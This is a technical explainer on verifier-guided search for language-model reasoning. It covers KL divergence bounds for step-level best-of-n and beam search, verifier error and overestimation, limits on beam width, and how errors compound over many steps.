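All four searches generate 80 steps of text, while best-of-914,000 would generate more than 18 million. The bound for best-of-N is close to ln N − 1 when N is large, so each further selection from four candidates multiplies the N needed to match the search by about 1.9. With two candidates per step instead of four, twenty selections have a bound of 3.9 nats, which matches best-of-128.

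A likelihood ratio of a trillion is a poor guide to typical outputs, because it applies only to an output whose every step gets the largest possible boost. But repeated selection can make a pattern common without coming near that limit. Suppose one candidate step in ten is a needless restatement, regardless of the earlier steps, and the verifier always scores restatements highest. Best-of-4 then picks a restatement 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and the average number of restatements in 20 steps rises from 2 to 6.9. The chance that at least half of the steps are restatements rises from about 1 in 140,000 to 11%. Best-of-4 over complete outputs could raise that chance to at most 1 in 35,000.

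A similar argument applies to beam search. With beam width b and e continuations per prefix, the average number of copies of any given output in the final pool is at most b · e^T times its original probability, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed b · e^T. With b = e = 4 and T = 20, the limit is about 4 trillion. Step-level best-of-16 also compares 16 candidates per round, but its limit is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. For the same amount of sampling, keeping several prefixes therefore greatly lowers the limit on how much selection can raise any one output's probability.

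Divergence can also grow linearly with depth in methods that, instead of choosing among samples, adjust the base model's probabilities for every token using an estimate of how good the finished output will be. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that if these estimates lie between 0 and B, the divergence is at most T · B/β, where T is the maximum number of tokens and β sets how strongly the method holds the output to the base model.

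### The bound as a measurement

Because the true KL divergence of a search is hard to calculate, researchers also use the bound as a stand-in for it. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a value estimator and used it for blockwise best-of-n with a small PaLM 2 model. They plotted each search's results against the summed bound and looked only at values below 10 nats, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that. For step-level best-of-4, the summed bound passes 10 nats at the sixteenth selection.

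In one experiment the score was the length of the reply, so that over-optimization could not confuse the result. Blockwise selection from 6 candidates produced about the same length and KL value as best-of-50. This fits the formula if the replies were about three blocks long, because three selections from 6 candidates and a single best-of-50 selection both have a bound of 2.9 nats.

In another experiment, Mudgal and colleagues scored replies for helpfulness and harmlessness and had a larger model compare them with the base model's. Replies built from shorter blocks generally won less often at a given KL value. That may be because the value estimator is less reliable when it has to choose between short blocks. Some of the apparent disadvantage may also come from how the chart measures KL. A short block has fewer plausible versions than a long one, so the bound probably overstates the divergence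 by more, and it does so at every selection.

### Gains in the score

The KL bounds limit how far the outputs can move but don't give the resulting rise in the verifier's score, which can be calculated in a simple model. Suppose that an output's score is the sum of T independent step scores, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The best of four draws from this distribution averages 1.03. Step-level best-of-4 gains that much at every step, or 20.6 over 20 steps. In a complete output, high and low step scores mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is √20, or 4.5. Best-of-4 over complete outputs therefore gains 1.03 × 4.5, or 4.6. In general, the gain from step-level selection grows in proportion to T, while the gain from best-of-N over complete outputs grows roughly as √(2T · ln N) once N is large.

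| Steps | Step-level best-of-4 | Best-of-4, complete outputs | Best-of-1,000, complete outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 14.5 |
| 80 | 82.4 | 9.2 | 29.0 |

On short outputs, best-of-1,000 gains more than choosing among four candidates at every step. By 20 steps it gains less, and best-of-N would need an N of about 280,000 to match step-by-step selection.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a matching result for step scores between 0 and 1. To raise the average score per step by a fixed amount ε, best-of-N needs an N that grows exponentially with T · ε². This is because nearly all long outputs have an average close to the base model's, by the law of large numbers. For example, if each step is equally likely to score 0 or 1, a 20-step output has a 0.6% chance of averaging at least 0.8, so it takes about 170 outputs to expect one.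 With 100 steps, it takes about 1.8 billion. Selecting the best of three candidates at each step gives an average of 0.875 at either length, because a step scores 0 only if all three candidates do.

Step-level selection is better here because it needs far fewer samples to reach a given KL divergence, not because it gains more score per nat. The same paper shows that, in this additive model, the best trade-off between score and divergence is the same whether one reweights single steps or complete outputs. In the normal example, best-of-914,000 has the same divergence as twenty selections from four candidates, and it would gain 21.7, slightly more than the 20.6 from step-level search. But 914,000 samples are too many to draw in practice, whereas step-level search can reach that divergence on an ordinary budget.

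### Quality and error

So far, a higher score in the model could reflect a gain of any kind. Now suppose each step score is the sum of the step's true quality and an independent verifier error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. The step score still has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with true quality is 0.8, which would make the verifier a good one.

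The search selects by score and can't separate the quality in a score from the error. On average, each part contributes to the gain in proportion to its variance, so 64% of the gain is quality and 36% is error. For step-level best-of-4 over 20 steps, the 20.6-point gain consists of 13.2 points of quality and 7.4 of error. For best-of-4 over complete outputs, the 4.6-point gain consists of 2.9 points of quality and 1.7 of error.

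Both parts grow with T, and in this model longer searches always improve true quality. Quality could fall only if the errors behaved differently among the highest scores. But as T grows, the score becomes a worse guide to the quality of what the search returns. Someone who set a passing mark using ordinary outputs and then applied it to searched ones would overestimate the quality of the searched outputs by 7.4 points on average. With best-of-4 over complete outputs, the overestimate would be 1.7 points.

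### Quantilization

AI safety researchers had studied limited selection well before PRMs. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer for cases where an agent's goal leaves out something its operators care about. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution.

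That guarantee holds because picking from the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so it multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q if costs are never negative. Best-of-n has the same guarantee with q = 1/n, but it selects a little less strongly than the quantilizer because its choice isn't always from the top fraction. Best-of-4 picks from the top quarter 68% of the time, and its KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats, compared with 1.39 for picking at random from that quarter.

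Over 20 steps, the guarantee for complete outputs weakens from a factor of 4 to a factor of 4²⁰ (about a trillion), the same as for a quantilizer that picks from the top trillionth of complete outputs. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each step does its own separate harm and doesn't affect later steps, the total expected harm still rises by at most a factor of 4. The large factors matter only when harm depends on a combination of steps. In the restatement example, the number of restatements rose 3.4-fold, while outputs made up mostly of restatements became about 15,000 times as common.

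The comparison also applies to searches that accept the first candidate above a threshold, such as the one by Uscidda and colleagues. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence of such a selection is ln(1/w), where w is the chance that a candidate passes, assuming the search can keep trying until one does. Each step contributes 1.39 nats if a quarter of candidates pass, which is more than twice the bound for best-of-4, but only 0.05 nats if 95% pass. A threshold search therefore concentrates its selection pressure on the steps where the base model usually fails the verifier's test.

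### When the sum overstates the pressure

The bound of 12.7 nats assumes that the verifier has different candidates to choose from at all 20 steps, but often it doesn't. For example, a competent base model will almost always continue "£52 divided by 4 is" in the same way. Beirami and colleagues give the example of an output with two equally likely values. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the verifier compares, but the formula keeps growing with n. In their tests with a Gemma model, there was already a clear gap between the formula and the divergence at about n = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

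For small n, the formula is fairly accurate unless one candidate dominates. With n = 4 and ten equally likely candidates, the true divergence is 0.63 nats, close to the formula's 0.64. With two equally likely candidates, it is 0.46. But if the base model writes one step 95% of the time, best-of-4 adds only 0.05 nats when the verifier scores that step higher, and 0.12 when it scores the alternative higher. If 15 of the 20 steps are this predictable, most of the pressure comes from the other five, which can add at most 3.2 nats.

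A step with low divergence can still make a rare mistake much more common. In this example, when the verifier scores the mistaken alternative higher, the alternative's probability rises from 5% to 19%, almost a fourfold increase, although the step adds only 0.12 nats.

The search itself can provide a better estimate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of one selection is at most the average of ln((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε), where ε is the base model's probability for the winning candidate. This expression is about 0.05 when the winner has a probability of 95%, but for very unlikely winners it approaches ln n, which is looser than the standard formula. They also propose a sharper estimator that never exceeds the standard formula. Tens of thousands of numerical tests support their conjecture that its average is also an upper bound, but they have not proved it. A step-level search could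 add up either estimate over its selections.

Candidates can also differ in ways that don't affect the answer. If a verifier consistently scores "The bill is therefore £52" higher than "So they pay £52", it adds to the KL divergence without changing the solution. Suppose the base model solves a problem 40% of the time and a search solves it every time. The change from wrong to right accounts for only ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. If the search really has a divergence of 12.7 nats, the other 11.8 come from its choice among correct solutions, including their method, length and wording, which makes no difference to a user who only wants the answer.

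The KL bounds hold even when steps depend on each other. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) applies the same single-selection bound to complete sequences in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. The score gains, however, rely on scores being independent and adding up, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* states that neither assumption holds for language models. For instance, a value estimate can't go above 1, so if the PRM gives a problem 0.4 at the start, all the later selections together can raise the score by at most 0.6, whether the search makes five of them or fifty. Dependence can also make the additive model underestimate the gain. If a search chooses a clear method at the second step, the base model may write better candidates at every step after that.

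## What happens when more candidates are compared at each step

A wider search, which compares more candidates at each step, can improve or worsen the result, depending mostly on which candidates receive the verifier's largest errors. In the normal model of quality and error, it always improves the result, because a fixed share of every gain in score is a gain in quality. The holiday-flat example, however, suggested that a long enough list leads to a worse choice.

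### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a verifier compares four candidates that all have a true value of 0.7, and its errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 0.76 because it is the one with the most favorable error.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that if n options are equally good and the errors in their scores are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest score is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With ε = 0.1, that is 0.06 for four options and 0.088 for sixteen. They were studying Q-learning, which trains a program to estimate each action's value using its own estimate of the value of the best next action, so an inflated maximum can feed into further estimates.

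Thrun and Schwartz also showed that the overestimate is largest when all the options are equally good, and that it disappears when the best option is so far ahead that errors can't make another look better. They therefore expected more overestimation in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games, where few moves are good.

In a search, scores are therefore most inflated where inflation does the least direct harm. If all four candidates are rewordings of the same step, the winner's score is too high, but any of them would have been a fine choice. Inflation makes the choice worse only when an inflated score ranks a bad candidate above a good one.

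Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the inflation keeps growing with the pool. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the highest score among equally good candidates is too high on average by 1.03σ for a pool of 4, 1.77σ for 16 and 2.51σ for 100.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

Dalal and colleagues use this inflation to derive a limit on how wide a beam search should be. In their model, a pool of n candidates contains one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct one is better by a gap Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. For large pools, taking the highest of the n − 1 wrong scores inflates that score by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). The correct candidate's score is not inflated this way because it has only one error.

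Search should help, on this account, as long as the bonus is smaller than the gap. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

The searches compare k² candidates at width k, so the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down. The last column of the table uses the exact average of the maximum instead of the approximate bonus.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool, n̂ | Largest useful width | Largest pool with the exact bonus |
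|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | about 450 |

The limit depends strongly on the verifier. If Δ/σ rises from 2 to 3, n̂ rises elevenfold. Dalal and colleagues reasonably conclude that improving the verifier is better than widening the beam.

The paper's values of n̂ are too low even by its own reasoning, because they come from a square-root formula that overstates the bonus. For 15 wrong candidates, this formula gives 2.33σ, but the true average is 1.74σ. A longer formula in the paper, not used for n̂, gives 1.77σ. There is also no abrupt change at the limit. With Δ/σ = 2 and 28 candidates, the correct one is still selected about half the time, compared with 1 in 28 for a random pick.

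The paper is also inconsistent about what the limit means. In the abstract, n̂ gives a width beyond which search degrades performance. In a remark in the theory section, the resulting width is a lower bound on the true safe width, and search may continue to help beyond it. The remark is right, so the limit can't show that a wider search does harm. A beam of width 4, for instance, loses the correct candidate only if at least four wrong ones outscore it. With Δ/σ = 2 and a pool of 16, the correct candidate comes first 59% of the time but stays in the beam 89% of the time.

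The paper's bound on the chance of a wrong choice is also loose. With Δ/σ = 3 and 16 candidates, it allows an error rate of up to 57%, while the actual rate in the model is 13%.

### One good candidate, or a fixed share of them

A more serious problem is the assumption that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, whatever its size. A pool of one is then always correct and a pool of 64 is 98% wrong, so the base model in effect gets worse as the pool grows. Dalal and colleagues defend the assumption as the hardest case for search, which is fair only for a pool of a given size.

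In step-level best-of-n, the base model draws every candidate from the same distribution. If a quarter of its steps are good at that point, a quarter of the candidates are good on average, whether the pool has 4 or 64. The next table compares the two assumptions for the same verifier, with Δ/σ = 2.

| Pool | Chance of choosing a good candidate, if exactly one is good | Chance of choosing a good candidate, if each is good with probability 25% |
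|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 92% | 41% |
| 4 | 82% | 60% |
| 16 | 59% | 90% |
| 64 | 38% | 98% |

The wrong candidates' scores are inflated in both columns. In the right-hand column, though, the good candidates also have several draws, so the highest score among them is inflated too.

The improvement in the right-hand column doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let p be the share of good candidates, and let m be the midpoint between the average score of good candidates and that of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a candidate with score s is good are

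p/(1 − p) · exp(Δ(s − m)/σ²).

These odds rise with s. Adding candidates can only raise the winning score or leave it unchanged, so the winner becomes more likely to be good. This holds for any gap above zero and any amount of noise. The improvement is slow if the verifier is nearly worthless, but it does not reverse at any width.

A test on complete outputs is consistent with this account. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) predicts whole best-of-N curves from an effective correlation between a reward model's scores and true quality. The effective correlation combines the positive correlations, weighted by 1 − β, with the negative ones, weighted by β. The paper fits one scale factor per task from the curve of a perfect selector, then predicts the curves for real reward models up to N = 30. Across 15 combinations of task and reward model, the average error was 2.9% of the measured quality.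 This error is small partly because a single output already achieves most of that quality. But the predictions also explained over 90% of the variance in 13 of the 15 curves. The other two had an effective correlation near zero, and their curves were almost flat, as expected from the Bayes argument for a verifier whose scores carry almost no information.

### What makes a wider choice worse

By the same argument, a larger pool of candidates from one distribution can lower quality only if, somewhere among the high scores, a higher score means a lower chance of being good. This can't happen if scoring errors follow the same normal distribution for good and bad candidates, but it can with other error distributions.

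Suppose 1% of the base model's candidates exploit a flaw in the verifier. They are always wrong and outscore all the others. Among the remaining candidates, a quarter are good and Δ/σ is 2, as before. In a second case, 1% of candidates instead get a random error large enough to make them win, and good and wrong candidates are equally likely to get it. The table gives the chance that the winner is good.

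| Pool | No outliers | 1% with huge random errors | 1% that exploit a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| 16 | 90% | 80% | 76% |
| 64 | 98% | 63% | 52% |
| 256 | 99% | 31% | 8% |

The three cases are nearly indistinguishable in pools of up to 4 candidates. A pool of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one outlier, and selection always picks an outlier when there is one.

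The middle column shows a simple version of heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. At the highest scores, the error is so large that the gap between good and wrong candidates hardly matters. If both kinds of candidate share the same error distribution, quality falls back towards that of a random candidate, here 25%. It can fall below that only if the errors favour bad candidates.

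They can do so without any special exploit. Suppose good candidates' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong candidates' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Up to a score of about 2.7, a higher score makes a candidate more likely to be good. Beyond that, a higher score makes it less likely, and above about 4.6 a candidate is less likely to be good than one chosen at random. This could easily happen with a PRM trained on many correct steps but few of the strange ways a step can go wrong.

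The rarity of good candidates limits what a search gains from a wider pool, but doesn't by itself make the results worse. If 1% of candidates are good and Δ/σ is 2, with no outliers, the chance of choosing a good one rises from 1% with a single candidate to 9% with a pool of 16, 21% with 64 and 42% with 256. The chance that the pool contains a good candidate rises faster, to 15%, 47% and 92%, so a search with a wider pool more often misses one that was there.

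Performance can decline if good candidates become rarer as the pool grows. A wider beam continues lower-ranked prefixes, which may be less likely to be viable. Sampling at a higher temperature to get more variety may produce more bad steps. Removing duplicates can also make good candidates rarer when there is one natural way to write the correct step and many ways to get it wrong. If ten candidates are "£52 divided by 4 is £13 each" and six contain different mistakes, removing duplicates leaves one correct candidate and six wrong ones. This is close to the model of Dalal and colleagues.

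Their other assumption is that the errors are independent "by construction", because the system samples and scores each candidate separately. But separate sampling and scoring don't guarantee independence, since candidates with the same misreading can share an error, as in the ticket problem. If that error raises only the scores of wrong candidates, it narrows or reverses the gap, however many candidates the search draws.

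A verifier's ROC curve is more useful here than its average accuracy. For every possible passing mark, the curve gives the share of good candidates that pass and the share of bad ones that pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this curve, together with how well the base model covers good outputs, determines how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable result. In a large pool, the end of the curve with the strictest passing marks matters most. With 64 candidates, the winner typically comes from the top 2% or so of scores, so a test set of 1,000 ordinary candidates has only about 16 in the relevant range.

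That makes a turning point hard to establish or rule out. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study how many sampled answers it takes to certify a whole curve of accuracy against the number of candidates. Some of those answers are needed to calibrate the tail of the score distribution. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they needed 79,133 answers to certify one curve. Most published curves on search have no comparable guarantee.

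### Beam widths from one to four

Dalal and colleagues tested their theory on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They used three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and widths from 1 to 4, so each selection compared up to 16 candidates. At width 1 there was no selection. Each search ranked candidates by the latest score alone, and they ran each setting with three random seeds.

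The experiment compared two kinds of score: the Math-Shepherd PRM and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. Each base model calculated the perplexity of its own output, and the search favored low perplexity, meaning the text in which the model was most confident. The table gives accuracy with standard errors.

| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
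|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 1.5 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 3.4 | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With the PRM, all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. Mistral reached 50.8% at width 2, dropped to 47.9% at width 3 and recovered at width 4. The standard errors are large enough that the dip could be chance. With perplexity, Qwen stayed level and the other two models got worse.

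If the runs are treated as independent, the gains with the PRM are about two standard errors each, while the losses with perplexity, 5.4 and 3.9 points, are only about 1.5 and 1.2. These figures are fairly good evidence that the PRM helps, but weak evidence that perplexity does harm. A question-by-question comparison might be more conclusive, since the same questions appear at every width.

The results also can't confirm the formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ for either score. They inferred the largest useful width, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, from the same accuracy figures that the theory is supposed to predict. The formula would fit any pair of scores where one helps and the other doesn't. No PRM search reached a turning point, and they acknowledge that finding one would take wider beams.

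If selecting steps by perplexity really does lower accuracy, perplexity must favour wrong steps at least some of the time. Noise alone couldn't lower accuracy, because a purely random score would pick at random among the base model's own steps, which is no worse than taking a single sample.

The paper's closer look at one subject doesn't settle this. On high-school biology with Mistral, accuracy was 63.0% at width 1 and 59.7% at width 4. In one problem, the search chose a path towards the wrong answer over a path towards the right one because it scored 0.009 higher (−3.0405 against −3.0496). Dalal and colleagues then looked at 25 questions that the model got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4, and found that the wrong answers consistently had higher scores. But a search that picks high scores will usually return higher-scoring answers than no search, whether they are right or wrong. The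 comparison is incomplete without the questions on which width 4 corrected a mistake, because scores may have risen just as much there.

They also found that the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections, and they suggest using such margins to tell whether a verifier can support a wider search. Small margins are an ambiguous warning sign, because the two best candidates may be equally good.

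Their other suggestion is a pilot run that compares width 2 with width 1. This is sensible, but the pilot has to be large. At about 70% accuracy, a 3-point gain reaches two standard errors only with roughly 1,900 questions per width, unless the analysis pairs results by question. They also propose subtracting the estimated inflation from the highest score, but don't test this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate wouldn't change the ranking. If the search subtracted it only from the leader, the runner-up would win whenever the two were close, and there is no obvious reason to trust the runner-up more.

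Machine translation is an earlier and clearer case of a model's confidence misleading a search. Translation systems commonly use beam search to look for the model's most probable translation. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that wider beams found more probable translations but that quality fell beyond a moderate width, partly because the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with exact search and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Narrow beams had worked well partly because they missed these empty translations. Here the error was concentrated in bad candidates, as in the right-hand column of the table on outliers.

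### Wider beams and repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared step-by-step search with repeated sampling, which generates complete outputs independently, without a verifier along the way. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as base models and measured coverage on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They tried PRMs as verifiers, and also outcome value models, which learn to estimate from a prefix whether the final answer will be right.

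Yu and colleagues found that search had higher coverage than repeated sampling when there were few outputs. As the number of outputs grew, search's lead shrank, and repeated sampling eventually overtook it. This held for both base models, both sets of problems and both kinds of verifier.

The methods were compared at equal numbers of outputs, which favours search. A beam search that returns b outputs writes several continuations of each kept prefix at every step, so it generates several times as much text as sampling b outputs independently. At equal compute, repeated sampling would have caught up with search sooner.

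Repeated sampling, on the other hand, does better on coverage. Its independent outputs are diverse, and each one adds a new chance of being right, whereas the outputs of a beam search may all descend from a few early prefixes. Repeated sampling can therefore overtake beam search even if beam search doesn't get worse as it gets wider. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time. Repeated sampling then has a coverage of 34% with 4 outputs, 81% with 16 and over 99% with 64. If a beam search loses every viable prefix in 30% of runs, whatever its width, and succeeds in the rest, its coverage stays at 70%. Beam search is then ahead up to 11 outputs and behind from 12 onwards.

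Coverage doesn't measure whether a user who needs one answer can pick the correct one from the outputs. A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) used automatic and manual checks and found that such solutions were common across models, problem sets and sampling methods. Beam search and tree search did not make them much rarer. Coverage counts these solutions as successes, and a method that returns more varied outputs has more chances to produce one.

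Yu and colleagues attribute the failures of search to the verifier, which misranks candidates until the search has pruned every valid path. The failures were worse on harder problems and on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data. Both results are what we would expect from a single selection. On a hard problem, fewer candidates are viable, so the search depends on the verifier ranking one or two of them above many wrong ones. On unfamiliar problems, the verifier's scores are less reliable, as Cinquin and colleagues also found for a small PRM.

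The paper's test of different numbers of candidates at a fixed b is more informative about width than the crossover with repeated sampling. When b grows, the search compares more candidates but also keeps more of them, and keeping more protects viable prefixes. With b fixed, the verifier simply has more candidates to choose from. A larger pool is at least as likely to contain a viable candidate, so if coverage falls, the search must be selecting worse prefixes or prefixes that are too similar to each other.

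Yu, Li and Wang (2026) published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. This title refers only to beam search, while the earlier one referred to verifier-guided search in general. The narrower claim is safer, because a search that can backtrack may still recover a viable prefix that the verifier first ranked too low.

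## What happens when errors repeat over many steps

Step-level best-of-n and beam search never return to a deleted prefix, so a single bad selection can make the right answer unreachable. Suppose that each selection leaves the search without a viable prefix with probability δ, given that it had one until then. The probability that the search still has a viable prefix after T selections is

(1 − δ)^T.

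With δ = 0.02, this is 67% after 20 selections. With δ = 0.05, it is 36%.

| δ | 5 selections | 20 selections | 80 selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 2% |

Step-level best-of-n ends with one output, so it reaches the right answer when it makes no error at any selection. For a 90% chance of this, the error rate per selection, δ, can be no more than about 0.5% over 20 steps or 0.13% over 80.

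The same arithmetic applies to the base model without a verifier. If each step it writes keeps the solution viable 90% of the time, a single output gets through 20 steps only 12% of the time. A search with δ = 0.05 gets through about three times as often. Even with compounding errors, search does at least as well as a single sample, unless the verifier often chooses worse than a random pick would. But because errors compound, long solutions need a much more accurate verifier than short ones.

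The formula also overstates the decline if δ is an average and the failures are concentrated in a few problems. Suppose δ is 20% on one problem in ten and zero on the rest, for an average of 2%. After 80 selections, the search has failed on nearly all the hard problems and none of the others, so it succeeds on 90% of problems, not the 20% calculated from the average. Failures can also be concentrated in a few steps. If only five of 20 steps give the verifier a real choice, and δ is 5% at each, the search succeeds 77% of the time.

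### A lower bound on failure

Joo and Klabjan derive a minimum for δ by modeling the verifier's score as the sum of the prefix's true value, a systematic bias and a random error. The random errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a pool with v viable and w non-viable candidates, Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the random errors are added.

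The proof sets a cutoff at a distance λ from the best viable candidate's error-free score. All the viable candidates stay below the cutoff with probability at least Φ(λ/σ)^v, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Each non-viable candidate exceeds the cutoff with probability at least 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ). If the viable candidates all stay below and at least one non-viable candidate gets above, greedy selection makes the wrong choice. Since the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

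P(wrong choice) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^v · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^w].

This holds for every λ, so we can choose the one that gives the highest bound. With one viable candidate, three non-viable ones and a lead of 2σ, the best bound is 6.5%, while the actual failure rate in this model is 18%.

Their second theorem averages over the pools that the base model might generate. If each of n candidates is viable with probability p, the pool contains no viable candidate with probability (1 − p)^n, and the search fails regardless of the scores. For mixed pools, the theorem uses the bound above. With p = 0.9, n = 4 and a lead of 2σ, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.16% on the failure rate per step, and the actual rate is 0.59%. At the actual rate, the search succeeds over 20 steps 89% of the time, compared with 12% when taking a single sample at each step.

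Joo and Klabjan warn that a larger pool also contains more non-viable candidates that could be selected through a lucky error. In this example, though, going from 4 to 16 candidates cuts the failure rate from 0.59% to 0.08%, which agrees with the earlier argument from Bayes' rule.

The chance of keeping a viable prefix to the end of the search is at most the product of (1 − δ_t) over all steps, averaged over possible search histories, where δ_t is the minimum failure rate at step t. This bound resembles the product at the start of this section. Because the average is taken after multiplying, it allows for some problems being much harder than others.

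These theorems prove that a search with a noisy verifier must sometimes fail, but they don't show how often a real search fails. Joo and Klabjan don't estimate Γ or σ for any PRM, and none of their experiments varies the depth.

Their definition of viability is also a problem because, taken literally, it makes every unfinished prefix viable, since a correction could follow any mistake. The theorems are informative only if "viable" means that the base model has a reasonable chance of recovering. But then a search that has deleted all its viable prefixes could still succeed by chance, so the product is no longer a strict limit.

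### How beam width changes the bound

A beam of width b loses its last viable prefix only if at least b non-viable candidates outscore every viable one at the same selection. If each of 15 non-viable candidates has an independent 5% chance of outscoring the best viable one, a greedy search, which keeps one candidate, has a 54% chance of losing its last viable prefix at that selection, while a beam of width 4 has only a 0.5% chance.

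That protection depends on the errors being independent. If all 15 candidates contain the same misreading and the verifier overrates it 5% of the time, it overrates either all of them or none. Both searches then fail 5% of the time, and widening the beam doesn't help. Joo and Klabjan say their independence assumption isn't meant to cover shared errors, which they address with a search method that favours dissimilar prefixes.

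One experiment added independent noise to a PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. Ordinary beam search fell from 71% accuracy to about 62% with noise of standard deviation 1, and to about 59% with a standard deviation of 3. (Elsewhere the paper gives 76% for the same search without noise.) If the PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, as is usual, noise of that size would outweigh the differences between them. Accuracy still fell by only about 12 points, probably because a search with purely random scores does about as well as a single sample.

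### Whether later selections are riskier

Joo and Klabjan claim in their abstract that non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive falsely high scores as depth increases. Their theory doesn't show this, because it assumes that the verifier's random error and the limit on its bias never increase with depth. A late selection is therefore at least as safe as an early one with the same pool and lead, although more steps mean more chances to fail.

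If the failure rate falls fast enough, the total risk levels off. Suppose δ is 5% for the first five selections and halves every five selections after that. The search then has a 62% chance of keeping a viable prefix through 20 selections, and the chance never drops below 60% no matter how long the solution is.

The available evidence fits the assumption that later scores are more reliable. Cinquin and colleagues tested one PRM with one base model. The correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They say reliability "degrades with reasoning depth", but they measured distance from the end, so the less reliable scores are the early ones. Part of the difference would appear even with a perfect value estimate, because early on the result still depends on steps the model hasn't written.

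### Small errors in the values

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors compound in a search that samples each next step instead of taking the best one. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of output y, and let g(y) be the weight that the user's goal gives y, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to draw outputs with probability proportional to p(y) · g(y). With these weights, that means excluding wrong answers and keeping the right answers in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

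The value V of a prefix is the average weight of the base model's completions from it. At each step, the method draws the next step with probability proportional to

p(step | prefix) · V(prefix + step).

With exact values, the outputs follow the target distribution exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues ask what happens when the values are slightly wrong.

In the paper's first example, the base model writes T letters, choosing each one from a, b and c with equal probability. An output is correct if it contains no c, so the target distribution chooses a or b with equal probability at each step. The verifier correctly gives zero to any prefix that contains a c, but it scores every other prefix ending in a too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The method then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2, a difference of about ε/4.

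Over T letters, this adds about εT/4 to the average number of a's. That number has a standard deviation of √T/2, so the shift is about ε√T/2 standard deviations, which grows with the square root of the length. The table shows the effect of a 10% error. The last column gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

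| Letters | Average a's, exact values | Average a's, ε = 0.1 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 letters, the two distributions hardly overlap, but every output is still correct because the verifier always rejects c. The example shows that a sampler can lose the right mixture of answers without losing accuracy. This matters if the user wants varied or representative outputs.

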